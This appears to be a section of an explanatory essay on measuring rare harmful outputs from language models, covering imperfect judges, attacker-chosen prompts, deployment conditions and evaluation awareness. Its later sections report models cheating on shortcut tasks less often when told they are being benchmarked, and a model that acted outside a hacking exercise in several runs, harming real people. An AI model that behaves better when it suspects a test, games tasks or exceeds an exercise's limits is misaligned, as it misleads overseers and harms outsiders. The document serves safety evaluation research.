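Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, and the oracle flags every harmful answer but also flags one safe answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, the oracle flags the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 safe ones, so 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

The measured failure rate is 0.00101, about 100 times the true rate. With a million answers, the 95% interval is roughly 0.00095 to 0.00107, and a larger sample would only narrow it around the wrong value. Even a perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of 0.001. Enumeration has the same problem, because its lower bound includes every answer that the oracle wrongly flags.

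Real oracles often do worse than one false alarm in 1,000. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 answers. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply these error rates:

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% |
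| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% |

The HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained for this task, would raise about 160,000 false alarms per million answers in the example above. The two Qwen models raise far fewer but miss most of the harmful answers. Their false alarm rates are also uncertain, because they are estimated from only two or three wrongly flagged answers.

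Newer and larger models can make many errors too. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model judges on conversations between people and AI companions. The judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, including 26% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary traffic, where most conversations look nothing like harmful ones. An oracle's error rate therefore depends on the inputs, just as the model's failure rate does. An analyst has to measure the oracle's error rate on answers like those in the test.

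If the analyst knows how often the oracle errs, the calculation can allow for it. Let p be the true rate of harm, s the share of harmful answers that the oracle catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The value of f has to be known very precisely. When p is 10⁻⁵ and f is 0.001, a 1% error in f changes the result by as much as p itself. Measuring f that precisely would take about 38 million safe answers with reliable labels.

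This kind of correction is more useful for common failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies statistical tests that use an imperfect judge to check whether a model's failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. The limits in its experiments range from 1% to 99%, and the lowest is still 1,000 times the rate in the example.

For rare harms, having people check every flagged answer usually takes less work. In the example, they would read about 1,010 answers instead of a million. But if they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add 10 answers to the 10 that are harmful and double the estimate. They also never see the harmful answers that the oracle missed. The analyst can estimate how many it misses by testing it on known harmful answers, but only if these resemble the ones the model produces.

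The errors also vary with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that model judges are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence.

These errors may distort comparisons between models less than they distort absolute rates. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same set of answers and often disagreed about individual ones, but their averages over many answers showed generally consistent trends.

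Methods that search for failures need an especially accurate oracle. The ideal form of importance sampling draws only answers that the oracle flags, in their original proportions, so 99% of its "failures" in the example would be false alarms. Attacks on language models can exploit the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model judges against 6,442 human-verified answers from adversarial tests and found them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. An attack can therefore seem more successful than an earlier one because the judge wrongly flags more of the answers it produces.

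### An attacker chooses the prompt

An average over random prompts is a poor estimate of an attacker's chance of success. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If one of 25 wordings has a probability of 0.0015 and the others are close to 0, the average is 0.00006, but an attacker who has found that wording can use it every time. Sending it 2,000 times gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer, compared with 11% for 2,000 random choices among the 25 wordings.

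When an attacker can choose the prompt, an analyst can treat it as a choice rather than a random event, as model checkers do with the actions in a Markov decision process without a fixed policy. For a short list of prompts, the analyst can bound the probability of failure for each and report the highest bound. For a small network, abstract interpretation can go further by proving that a whole box of inputs is safe, which covers every input the attacker could choose from that box.

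No such list or box of inputs covers everything someone might type into a chatbot. Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model fail, can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt found. Eshra and colleagues point out that the search can't show how probable failure is, because it shifts the distribution towards prompts that cause failure. A safety report therefore needs both a failure rate for ordinary use and the results of a serious attempt to break the model.

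A developer can also add filters around the model and test the combination. Wadhwa and colleagues note that this doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can remove the filters. Such models should be judged by their results without filters.

### Settings, tools and long conversations

Even without an attacker, a deployed model can run under different conditions from those the guarantee covers, such as a different sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and a safe one with probability 0.999. At temperature 0.7, the probability of the harmful token falls to about 0.00005, and at temperature 1.5 it rises to about 0.01.

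In a long conversation, the model's input includes all its earlier answers, so a test of single questions doesn't cover most of the inputs that occur in use. Suppose each answer is harmful with probability 10⁻⁵. A conversation with 50 answers would contain a harmful one with probability about 0.0005, but only if the rate stays the same throughout, which a test of single questions can't establish. Tools also add outside text to the input, such as a web page, which may contain instructions from an attacker who never talks to the model directly.

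The best remedy is to test whole conversations with the same settings and tools users will have. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often a model misbehaves in contexts resembling real use. Like any method based on plain sampling, it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. For models with public weights, Wadhwa and colleagues suggest publishing a verified rate of risky prompts for a stated oracle and prompt distribution. Anyone who adopts the model could then recompute the rate for the prompts they expect.

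### Suspicion of being tested

A test can also fail because the model recognises it. Anthropic measured this in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

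*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the test results are too good or by how much.

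The size of the effect seems to vary between models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse.

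*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task that tempts the model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated only slightly less, in 53% of runs rather than 57%. The result comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

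More samples can't correct this kind of bias. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs that look like tests and in 34% of real tasks. A typical 95% interval is 3% to 14% with 100 test runs and 6.5% to 7.5% with 10,000. The interval narrows because the random error shrinks, but the 27-point gap between tests and real tasks stays the same. An exact calculation would have the same gap. Enumerating every possible answer to a prompt that looks like a test gives the right probability for that prompt, but real users send different prompts.

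Testers could instead estimate the gap by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. This only measures the effect of signs that the testers think of, and a task may look artificial even without those signs. Testers could also suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness. The blogger akulakov describes an experiment in which doing this made Claude Mythos Preview slightly more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse. Developers could also make tests harder to recognise. Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests from the training data in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, but acknowledges that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

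A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

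Researchers at the institute then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discarding those runs could make the estimated failure rate far too low.

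Real use is the most direct check, because the model is not being tested, whether or not it classifies the situation as a test. But someone still has to find the failures, and an oracle that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would raise about a million false alarms among a billion real answers.
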